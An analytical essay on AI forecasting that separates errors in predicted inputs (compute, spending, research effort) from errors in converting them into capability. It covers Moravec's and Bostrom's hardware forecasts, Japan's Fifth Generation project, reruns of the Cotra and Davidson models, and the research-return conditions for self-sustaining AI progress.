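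Moravec argued that AI researchers had never been able to afford a supercomputer. A few laboratories did receive Connection Machines, but these were awkward to program. In 1992 Moravec made half a dozen attempts to use one and never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, when an ordinary desktop workstation already gave 20. Moravec also conceded, as a minor reason, that McCarthy and others had not thought faster machines were necessary, so the shortfall in computing power was partly a choice.

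Moravec used a small model to test whether having fewer researchers with more powerful computers would bring human-level AI sooner. In the model, a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each have a computer that costs the same. The computers start at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computation halves every year, so the computers are fast enough in year 20. With half the researchers and twice the computing power each, they are fast enough in year 19. With only ten researchers, each with a $10 million supercomputer, they are fast enough in year 14, but Moravec didn't believe that ten people could get through all the necessary trial and error by then.

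That admission means that computing power alone does not determine the date. Hanson responded that the model needed a production function, a formula for how quickly researchers make discoveries given their numbers and their machines. Without one, Moravec could not say how much the missing MIPS had slowed progress. Hanson noted that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people that day.

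Hanson also objected to the evidence. Chess, vision, speech and handwriting programs had improved along with hardware, but many AI researchers had avoided those subjects because they seemed to need so much computation, and had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. Faster machines might do little for a program that lacks common sense, even though they had helped with chess. Moravec thought these researchers had made "a giant mistake", because most human intelligence is unconscious and needs vast computation as well as vast knowledge. When pressed, he agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power, but still held that hardware determined the pace of progress at the time.

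Even so, the shortfall Moravec described was real, at least for a typical program. The claim that better machines would have brought earlier progress is fairly convincing for seeing and hearing, where progress followed as soon as the machines improved. Moravec theorised that the same was true of reasoning and common sense, but had little evidence for it.

### Forecasts that named their price

*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) looks back on Moravec's forecasts, which openly depended on inputs. In 1974 Moravec estimated that a brain does about a trillion operations a second, and that a programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings could build a computer to match it in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s it was obvious that AI would not get such a programme. Moravec then allowed about 20 years, assuming as much effort as the nuclear weapons laboratories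 put in. By the mid-1980s even that looked unlikely.

Moravec's 1978 essay relied on a different assumption, that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five. He therefore expected a million dollars to buy computing power equal to a human brain within ten years. The price fell much more slowly. In 1997, nine years after the deadline, the US government was paying $94 million for a machine that did 3 trillion operations a second. That is about $31 million for each trillion, compared with the $1 million Moravec had expected.

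Both forecasts would probably have failed even if computers had been cheaper. Moravec later raised his estimate of the brain's computing power from 1 trillion operations a second to 10 trillion, and then to 100 trillion. If the last figure is right, the computer he wanted in 1974 would have been a hundred times too slow.

Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, estimated that human-level AI would need 10 trillion operations a second. This forecast is a useful control because the hardware did arrive. Moravec's essay *The Universal Robot* put the requirement at ten thousand Cray 2s, the Cray 2 being one of the fastest supercomputers of its day. In the book, Moravec extended the price trend and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $10,000 machine to do so in about 2020 or 2030. Virginia Tech passed 10 trillion operations a second in 2004 by connecting 1,100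 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, so the supercomputer arrived early, but human-level AI did not arrive with it.

Moravec's forecast is an imperfect control because the hardware existed but AI researchers did not have it. Moravec noted that the supercomputers of the early 2000s were not available for robotics, and his own company was building vehicles that ran on about a billion operations a second. His estimate also covered only the computation needed to run a mind. The training and experiments needed to find the right program could take much more.

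In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) allowed for a delay between hardware existing and AI researchers getting access to it. He used Moravec's 100 trillion operations a second as a lower estimate for the brain and expected the best supercomputers to reach it between 2004 and 2008. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade, "depending on how much funding is forthcoming". He also noted that chips were improving because the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on research, and that this spending would level off sooner or later.

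Bostrom's original paper outlined a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the century. Its hardware forecast was good. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 trillion operations a second, but that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. By 2008, Bostrom put the chance of superhuman AI by 2033 at less than 50%. The forecast of superhuman AI can't count as a failure yet, because 2033 has not come.

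One of Bostrom's arguments now looks weaker. His paper dismissed AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s as irrelevant to the future, on the grounds that its cause, computing power stuck at 1 MIPS, had gone. This assumes that faster machines would have been enough to prevent the stagnation, but they would have removed only one of the obstacles if AI had also been short of ideas.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

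Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project is a clearer comparison case because it did receive funding and staff. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 to build parallel computers that would reason by logical inference. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project received ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers over its ten years.

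Engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation computer project built the machines. According to Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project*, Japan's trade ministry unveiled the first one in 1988 and planned to have it on the market by 1991. Hardly anyone in Japan or abroad wanted it, even when the ministry gave the software away, and the government ended its support in 1992.

Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought that the project's most valuable product was the plan itself, which had brought Japan's experts together and given industry a shared view of the future. That is a reasonable defence of the project as a way of organising research, but the forecast that businesses would be using the machines by the early 1990s was still wrong.

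The project's trouble began after its hardware was working. It didn't stop for lack of money, though more money might have produced a better machine. Moravec's reply to Hanson suggests a possible reason for the trouble. American robotics laboratories also built special-purpose computers, and they usually took about five years to get the hardware and software working. By then, ordinary computers offered the same power for less money.

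### The test applied

Only the fusion plan clearly relied on inputs that fell short and also has a serious case that the full inputs would have made a difference. Even then, they would more plausibly have sped up a reactor than delivered one in 1998.

| Forecast | Did it rely on an input? | Did the input fall short? | Would the goal have followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERDA, 1976: demonstration reactor in 1998 | Yes, a budget for every year | Yes, Congress provided 29% | Perhaps, but quite possibly later than 1998 |
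| AI researchers' hopes in the 1960s and 1970s | Some did, but McCarthy thought existing computers were enough | Yes, for a typical program | Perhaps for reading and speech, but not for human-level AI |
| Moravec, 1974: brain-scale computer in ten years | Yes, an Apollo-scale programme | Yes, it never began | Unlikely, since Moravec later raised the requirement a hundredfold |
| Moravec, 1978: human equivalence for $1 million by about 1988 | Yes, a thousandfold fall in prices | Yes, computers stayed far too expensive | Unlikely, for the same reason |
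| Moravec, 1988: brain-scale supercomputer before 2010 | Yes, the trend in prices | No, though AI researchers could not use the machines | It did not follow when the hardware arrived |
| Bostrom, 1998: a case for superhuman AI by about 2033 | Yes, hardware and funding for AI laboratories | Not the hardware, which arrived by 2005 | Too early to say |
| Fifth Generation, 1982: reasoning computers in wide use | Yes, ten years of government support | No, the support lasted and the machines worked | It did not follow |

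## Were recent forecasts too slow because inputs grew faster than expected?

Since 2020, companies have spent heavily on chips and AI has improved faster than most forecasters predicted, the opposite of what happened to the fusion planners. Forecasters may have underestimated the inputs, but a forecast can miss in two ways. The forecaster can be wrong about how much labour, compute or capital arrives (an input error) or about what a given amount of input produces (a conversion error).

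The way to separate them is to rerun the forecast with the inputs that actually arrived. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each tripling of compute adds 10 points to a benchmark score, which now stands at 40, and expects compute to triple within a year. The forecast is 50. A year later compute has grown ninefold and the score is 65. Ninefold growth is two triplings, so with the right compute the forecaster's own rule would have given 60. Of the 15-point miss, 10 points are input error and 5 are conversion error. In general,

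outcome − forecast = (rerun − forecast) + (outcome − rerun)

where the first bracket is the input error and the second is the conversion error.

A forecast can be rerun with new inputs only if the forecaster used a repeatable method. A survey respondent who writes "50" from intuition provides no such method. For a distant milestone such as transformative AI, the outcome is also still unknown, so a rerun can show how far the input error moved the date, but the conversion error can't be calculated yet.

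### What Cotra and the superforecasters expected

Cotra's 2020 model treated spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency as separate trends, so each can be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered some questions close to Cotra's inputs. Hadshar compared their forecasts with Cotra's in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

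| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters, 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | About $490 million in 2025 |
| Operations a dollar buys, in billions of billions | 0.4 in 2025, revised to 3.8 in 2022 | 0.7 in 2024 | 4.2 by 2023 |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 9 months, on data up to 2022 |

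The $490 million is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Cotra's spending forecast was therefore too high by a factor of about two. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive known run as of July 2026 had cost only hundreds of millions of dollars. Some companies may have kept larger runs secret, but on this evidence, underestimating spending on training runs does not explain why Cotra's 2050 date was late.

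In 2022, Cotra raised the 2020 figure for compute per dollar almost tenfold, because newer chips were two to three times as powerful, big companies paid a third to a half of the rental prices Cotra had used, and training runs were using more of each chip's capacity. The low original figure had made the forecast too slow, which partly offset the error in spending that made it too fast.

The superforecasters were much less accurate on spending. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, so the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was already too low in the year they gave it. Their reasons, which Hadshar collected, were sensible at the time. Training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million for years, technology companies were cutting budgets, and recent research suggested that larger models would run short of data. One team wrote, "Maybe the recent spending spree was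 just researchers showing off". The tournament closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Hadshar then put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model and changed nothing else. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The largest cause was slower growth in spending on training runs. Cotra expected this spending to double every 2.5 years after 2025, while the superforecasters expected it to double every 8.4 years. A similar swap moved the median from 2036 to 2065 in an Epoch AI model, which estimates the compute requirement from trends in language models instead of from the brain.

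Even so, the inputs don't account for most of the superforecasters' doubts. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, they gave a 3.75% chance that by then AI would make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. They must have disagreed with Cotra about something else, such as how much compute transformative AI needs or whether it would speed up the economy that much.

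Forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. On that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same pattern in contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023.

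Low expectations for spending may have caused some of these misses. But the tournament asked about spending and benchmarks separately, so nobody knows what the superforecasters would have said about the Olympiad if they had known a training run would soon cost $490 million.

An earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus gives only weak evidence of the conversion error, in which forecasters underestimate what compute can do. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that forecasters had expected too much growth in compute and too little progress on benchmarks. This would suggest a conversion error if the compute questions had tracked the compute used for AI. But they relied on a ranking of the world's supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines had none of the graphics chips that AI companies use. Prieto doubted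 that the ranking had much to do with AI progress.

### Rerunning Davidson's model

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the most informative rerun, in which John Crox updated Davidson's 2023 model in 2025 with Epoch AI's measurements. The original model had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. The new figures gave about 12-fold, roughly fourfold from training compute multiplied by threefold from algorithms. Over five years, effective compute would grow about 100-fold at the original rate and about 250,000-fold at the new one.

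Crox also cut the effective compute that the model required for full automation by a factor of 5,000, because Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. The 2.5% was a guess, and Crox admitted that it was hard to ground in data.

The faster growth alone moved the date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034, the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. Crox's headline date of about 2030 averages several scenarios, which range from 2026 in the most aggressive to 2035 in the most conservative.

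Faster growth accounts for about five years of the eleven-year change if growth is corrected first, and about three if the requirement is corrected first. The order matters because a lower requirement saves more time when growth is slow. In either order, the lower requirement accounts for more than half of the change. The requirement correction adjusts how the model converts effective compute into capability, and it rests on Crox's guess. Astral Codex Ten attributes the whole move to 2030 to Epoch AI's numbers, which overstates the effect of faster growth.

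There is a similar dispute about Cotra's model. Astral Codex Ten argues that the compute requirement was about right and that the forecast failed because Cotra assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. In a comment on Hadshar's follow-up post, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Kokotajlo agreed and said that a more reasonable requirement would give a median of about 2030 with all Cotra's other inputs unchanged.

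Either correction could therefore bring Cotra's date close to today's forecasts, so getting a plausible date from a corrected model is no evidence for the correction. Nobody can measure how much compute transformative AI requires until someone has built it.

### Why did algorithms improve so fast?

Effective compute grew faster than forecast partly because training compute did. By Astral Codex Ten's figures, training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, while Davidson's model implied slightly less than twofold. Companies spent somewhat more than the model assumed and also trained each model for longer, which neither Cotra nor Davidson had allowed for. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, the faster growth in training compute explains somewhat less than half of the underestimate, and faster algorithmic progress explains the rest.

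The algorithmic part is harder to classify, because algorithmic efficiency is something that research inputs produce. It might have grown quickly because companies put in far more research effort than expected, or because each unit of effort achieved more. In Davidson's model,

growth in algorithmic efficiency = (growth in research effort)^r

where both growth figures are yearly multiples and r is the return to research. Davidson set r at 1.25 and had effort growing about 18% a year, which gives 1.18^1.25, or an efficiency gain of about 23% a year. Crox needed a threefold gain. He kept r at 1.25 and raised the growth in effort until the formula gave the right answer, which took 2.4-fold growth a year.

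By doing this, Crox treated the whole algorithmic miss as an input error. But the 2.4 doesn't measure how many researchers companies hired or how many experiments they ran. If r were 2, effort would have had to grow only 1.7-fold a year. If effort had grown at Davidson's original 18%, r would have had to be about 6.6, far above the estimates Crox relied on. So more research effort than Davidson expected is very likely part of the explanation, but these figures can't show how large a part.

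Cotra may also have underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. Cotra's main source found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test such as matching AlexNet. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and is faster on hard ones, where more improvements remain to be found. If that explains the error, Cotra could have been wrong even with exact figures for future researchers and chips.

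### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that if they said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to eighteen months.

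| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

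Todd had been more bullish than most on both tests, so the typical forecaster missed by more. His forecast of a 6-hour time horizon by the end of the year looked on track. Forecasters have so far been right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output.

Only the error in the revenue forecast concerns inputs, and only indirectly, because companies use revenue to buy chips but revenue also depends on how capable the models already are. The timing further weakens the link, since companies had to arrange most of the chips behind the September 2026 models before they earned the July 2026 revenue.

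The revenue forecast was also off by much less than the FrontierMath forecast. Revenue passed the superforecasters' figure at least five months early, while FrontierMath scores came within three points of Todd's forecast for 2030 more than three years early. If revenue were a good guide to the inputs, most of the FrontierMath miss would have to be conversion error.

The forecasts for 2025 are a reason to doubt that errors in revenue forecasts are a good guide to errors in capability forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of that year, when the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters in the same survey underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

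Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts missed. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. That could be an input error or a conversion error, because a capability trend can speed up through extra compute or better use of it. He also misjudged how benchmark scores reflect progress. A rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Better knowledge of chip purchases would not have prevented this conversion error.

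The biggest miss was in research mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, and the median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The respondents didn't state their input assumptions, but a rough calculation shows how much of the miss inputs could explain. Suppose they had pictured effective compute growing 2.5-fold a year, as in Davidson's original model, when it was really growing 12-fold. The growth they expected over 30 years would then have taken about 11, putting the forecast at around 2035. The remaining nine years would still be error in converting inputs into capability.

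### AI 2027 and the opposite error

The AI 2027 scenario was too fast, at least for its first year. By July 2026, newer data had raised Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimate of progress from 65% of the scenario's pace to about 75%. Todd estimates 70–90%. The figure depends partly on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging over categories, such as revenue or benchmarks, gave the earlier 65%, but averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, with a median of 84%.

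Inputs explain little of the shortfall that Lifland and Kokotajlo could measure. Compute grew mostly as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted, but this doesn't seem to have left the company short of chips.

The clearest shortfall was in capability. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. By the end of the year, AI was also speeding up research less than the scenario predicted, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated how much it was helping at the start. Both shortfalls are conversion errors. A third apparent shortfall came from a mistake in a graph. Time horizons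 grew at 66% of the pace of the curve published with the scenario, but at 104% of the pace of the curve the model should have produced.

The largest training run may have been much smaller than the scenario assumed. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess in February 2026 was that no company had yet carried out a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. A smaller run could have held back the models' scores even while companies' total compute grew on schedule. But Lifland and Kokotajlo are very unsure of their guess, and AI companies rarely publish their training compute. Without those figures, nobody can rerun the scenario with the right inputs to find out how much of the shortfall in scores a smaller run would explain.

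## How much progress does more research effort buy?

A forecaster who knew exactly how many researchers and chips an AI company would have in 2030 would still need a rule for turning them into better algorithms. Most models of AI progress borrow one that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. It combines labour and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort (R), and relates it to algorithmic efficiency (A):

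dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

The left side is how fast efficiency is improving, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. *GATE* uses the same equation with spending in place of effort.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the effort produces improvements twice as fast. But a thousand researchers will often try the same ideas, so λ is probably below 1. At λ = 0.4, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 32%, since 2^0.4 is 1.32.

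The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

If β is positive, the same effort produces slower growth as efficiency rises. At β = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 24%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

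Now suppose efficiency grows at a steady rate. The right side must then stay constant, so R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. In other words, λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, which gives

growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R = λ ÷ β

This ratio is the return to research, the r that Crox kept at 1.25 when updating Davidson's model. If a company triples its research effort every year, a return of 1 would triple its algorithmic efficiency each year, a return of 2 would multiply it by 9, and a return of 0.5 would multiply it by 1.7.

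### Slower growth, a freeze and a cut

The ratio describes the pace at which progress settles once effort has grown steadily for some time. It is little help in predicting the first few years after that growth changes. If money runs short, a company's research effort might grow more slowly, stop growing or shrink, and the equation gives a different result for each. The table assumes that effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year, and that λ and β are both 0.4.

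| Research effort from now on | Efficiency gain in year 1 | Gain in year 3 | Gain in year 5 | Total after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps tripling every year | 3.0-fold | 3.0-fold | 3.0-fold | 243-fold |
| Doubles every year | 2.8-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.2-fold | 79-fold |
| Stays at today's level | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.4-fold | 18-fold |
| Halves at once, then stays there | 2.1-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold | 12-fold |

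Slower growth in effort has little effect at first. Efficiency still rises 2.8-fold in the first year, and even after five years it is growing slightly faster than the twofold rate that the ratio predicts.

If a company holds its research effort constant, it keeps finding improvements, but each one takes more work than the last, so growth falls towards zero without reaching it. If it halves its effort, growth also drops immediately. By the fifth year, though, it is improving at nearly the same rate as a company that held its effort constant, because it has more of the easy discoveries left to make.

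A temporary cut is much less serious. If the company halved its effort once and then went back to tripling it every year, its efficiency would end up half what it would otherwise have been. At threefold growth a year, that is a delay of seven to eight months.

The return alone does not determine how quickly a slowdown takes effect. If λ and β were both 1, the return would still be 1, but frozen effort would give a 2.1-fold gain in the first year and only 1.3-fold in the third. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the return and still disagree about the next few years. Estimates of the return, which is the ratio of λ to β, are more reliable than estimates of either value separately. *GATE* assumes that λ is 0.4, takes a return of 1.25 from earlier research, and divides 0.4 by 1.25 to get a β of 0.32.

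### Evidence from other industries and from software

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) measures research productivity in several industries. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, it found that steady progress has required more and more research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. This is strong evidence that β is positive.

Chip researchers needed ever more effort to keep up the pace of improvement, but that effort was still extremely productive. Davidson has estimated that the cost of computation halved about seven times with each doubling of cumulative research spending on computer hardware, or about five times for the chips used in AI, though both figures may be too high.

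Bloom's team estimated the return by dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research input. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applied this and more elaborate statistical methods to software, including Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers have updated it often since 2013. Stockfish's efficiency can be measured by how much computation it needs to play at a given standard, which falls as the program improves. Progress was uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when the developers added neural networks.

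The central estimates of the return to research effort were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. The 90% range for image recognition was 0.8 to 2.4.

Even that range may be too narrow, because it is hard to say what counts as effort. For chess, the input could be the handful of people who work on the best programs or everyone in the world who researches game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count usually grows faster, which makes the return look lower. Bloom's team dropped the falling price of light as a case because they could not add up all the research behind it, from electric generators to LEDs. More seriously, Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort they tried explained progress significantly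 better than assuming that effort made no difference.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, adjusts the image recognition estimate. Eth and Davidson reason that better algorithms for training models are only one kind of software progress. Better prompting and faster ways of running models add to it, which might double the return. Software also gives AI systems new abilities that measures of efficiency miss, and that might double the return again. Their best guess is therefore about 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the supply of chips stops growing, because more computing power probably helped researchers find the past improvements.

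The doublings and the cut are judgements rather than measurements, but the difference between 0.5 and 2 matters. If effort tripled every year for five years, efficiency would rise 16-fold with a value of 0.5 and 59,000-fold with a value of 2.

### Where the estimate of about 1 comes from

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to AI research effort at about 1. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so the ratio of the two growth rates is 1.

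The efficiency figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared models from 2012 to 2023. The effort figure is harder to get. In principle, it is an average of the growth rates of researchers, experiment compute and the inference compute that AI workers run on, weighted by how much a company spends on each, but nobody outside the companies knows the weights. Total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. If researchers' pay were a third of research spending, staff grew 2.5-fold a year and experiment compute grew 3.3-fold, effort would have grown about threefold a year.

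These numbers are not closely comparable. The efficiency trend covers the whole field over eleven years, while the staff figures cover a few companies over about two. Many of a company's employees aren't researchers, and the world's stock of chips is a poor guide to how many one company uses for experiments. If research effort across the field grew more slowly than threefold before 2023, which seems likely, the return was above 1.

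The calculation also leaves out the growth of inference compute, because companies probably still spend much less on it than on staff and experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting this would make effort grow faster, but comparing that faster growth with the threefold efficiency trend would be misleading, because the trend comes from before coding agents were common.

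Estimates of efficiency growth differ even more. The table shows the return each estimate would imply if effort had tripled every year. The last column gives the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs.

| Growth in efficiency a year | What it measures | Return | Extra research effort needed per unit of capability |
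|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training, 2012–2023 | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | The whole process of building a model | 1.1 | 13% |
| 6.3-fold | Training, counting software improvements only | 1.7 | 9% |
| 10-fold | The whole process of building a model | 2.1 | 7% |

The 6.3-fold figure comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which says that training efficiency now doubles about every four and a half months. Companies could narrow the range by publishing how much compute they use to train their models. Public estimates have been unreliable since 2024.

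### The test for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their test multiplies three numbers:

return to research × extra effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from efficiency > 1

They set the first number, the return, to 1. They estimate the third from the relationship between training compute and scores on the index, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more compute. On that basis, tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. The second number is unknown and has to be at least 0.15 for the product of the three to exceed 1.

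Suppose one step of the feedback loop triples efficiency and the next model gains seven points. If each point makes the company's research about 15% more productive, seven points roughly triple its research effort. With a return of 1, that is just enough to triple efficiency again, even if the company hires nobody and buys no more chips. If each point raises productivity by more than that, the next step takes less time.

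Each point has raised engineers' productivity by an estimated 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were saying that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, tripling efficiency would raise research effort only 1.9-fold, the next step would be smaller still, and the loop would die out without new staff and chips.

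Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and an engineer who works four times as fast does not make research as a whole four times as fast. If the true gain were twofold, a point would be worth about 4%.

On the other hand, 9% is an average over a period in which the value of a point was rising. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as productive by the end of the first eight points and four times as productive by the end of the last eight, the recent points would be worth 13% each, close to the threshold. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled, mostly because of AI, suggests that the figure has continued to rise since Cunningham and colleagues published theirs in September.

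The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the threshold is 7%, and AI has already passed it if the 9% figure is right. If efficiency has been growing only 1.5-fold a year, AI is still far below the threshold.

Tadepalli uses simulations to handle the uncertainty. In this version of the model, AI helps research in two ways: by becoming able to do more of the tasks, and by getting more work out of each chip on tasks it can already do. Progress must be fast enough on both, because many mediocre AI researchers cannot replace a brilliant one, and a brilliant one is of limited use if the company can run only a few copies. The estimated return was 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations. That share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest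 efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

Passing the test once would not guarantee endless acceleration. AI may be much better at improving some parts of the process than others, and the parts it cannot improve would then hold back the rest. METR found a sign of this when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents quickly found cheap improvements, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of compute, while spending on human researchers continued to produce results. Acceleration could also stall if research ran short of compute for experiments.

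### Why the test matters for input assumptions

While the loop is too weak to sustain itself, progress depends on outside inputs, and the loop multiplies their effect. If G stands for the product of the three numbers in the test, steady growth follows

growth rate of A = r × growth rate of outside inputs ÷ (1 − G)

With a return of 1 and each point worth 9%, G is about 0.56, so efficiency grows 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI's help. But halving the growth of outside inputs would still halve efficiency growth in the long run. A forecast made under these conditions therefore needs a projection of those inputs, however much of the research AI is doing.

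As G approaches 1, the same outside inputs produce faster and faster progress. Above 1, the formula no longer applies because there is no steady rate, and progress accelerates even if the company's staff and chips stay fixed. More chips would still help, and they would affect how soon G passed 1. After that, a wrong forecast of chip purchases would lead to errors about how fast progress accelerated, but not about whether it continued.

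The condition becomes simpler if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research effort is then proportional to efficiency, because making AI workers twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many. Putting A in place of R in the research equation gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the return is above 1. Forethought illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers and the second takes three. The first doubling takes two months, after which there are two AI researchers, who can write the next three papers in a month and a half. If the second doubling took six papers instead, it would need three months, and progress would slow down.

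*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that this describes an explosion in the number of AI researchers rather than in their intelligence. Since the company could also use its discoveries to make them smarter, the result is something of a lower bound. Even so, because the best estimate of the return is about 1, small errors in either direction lead to opposite forecasts.

### What AI researchers think would happen with half the inputs

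In their survey, Grace and colleagues instead asked AI researchers to imagine a decade with less of each input. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the wording and the median answers from the previous round.

| What respondents imagined about the past decade | Median reduction in AI progress, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
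| Half as much work on training datasets | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Hardware costs falling 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

In 2023, respondents again judged that hardware costs had the largest effect. Researcher effort again ranked near the bottom, as did progress in algorithms, which had ranked near the top a year earlier. Opinions about every input varied widely. Grace and colleagues took the fairly even spread of effects across the five inputs as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main cause of AI progress.

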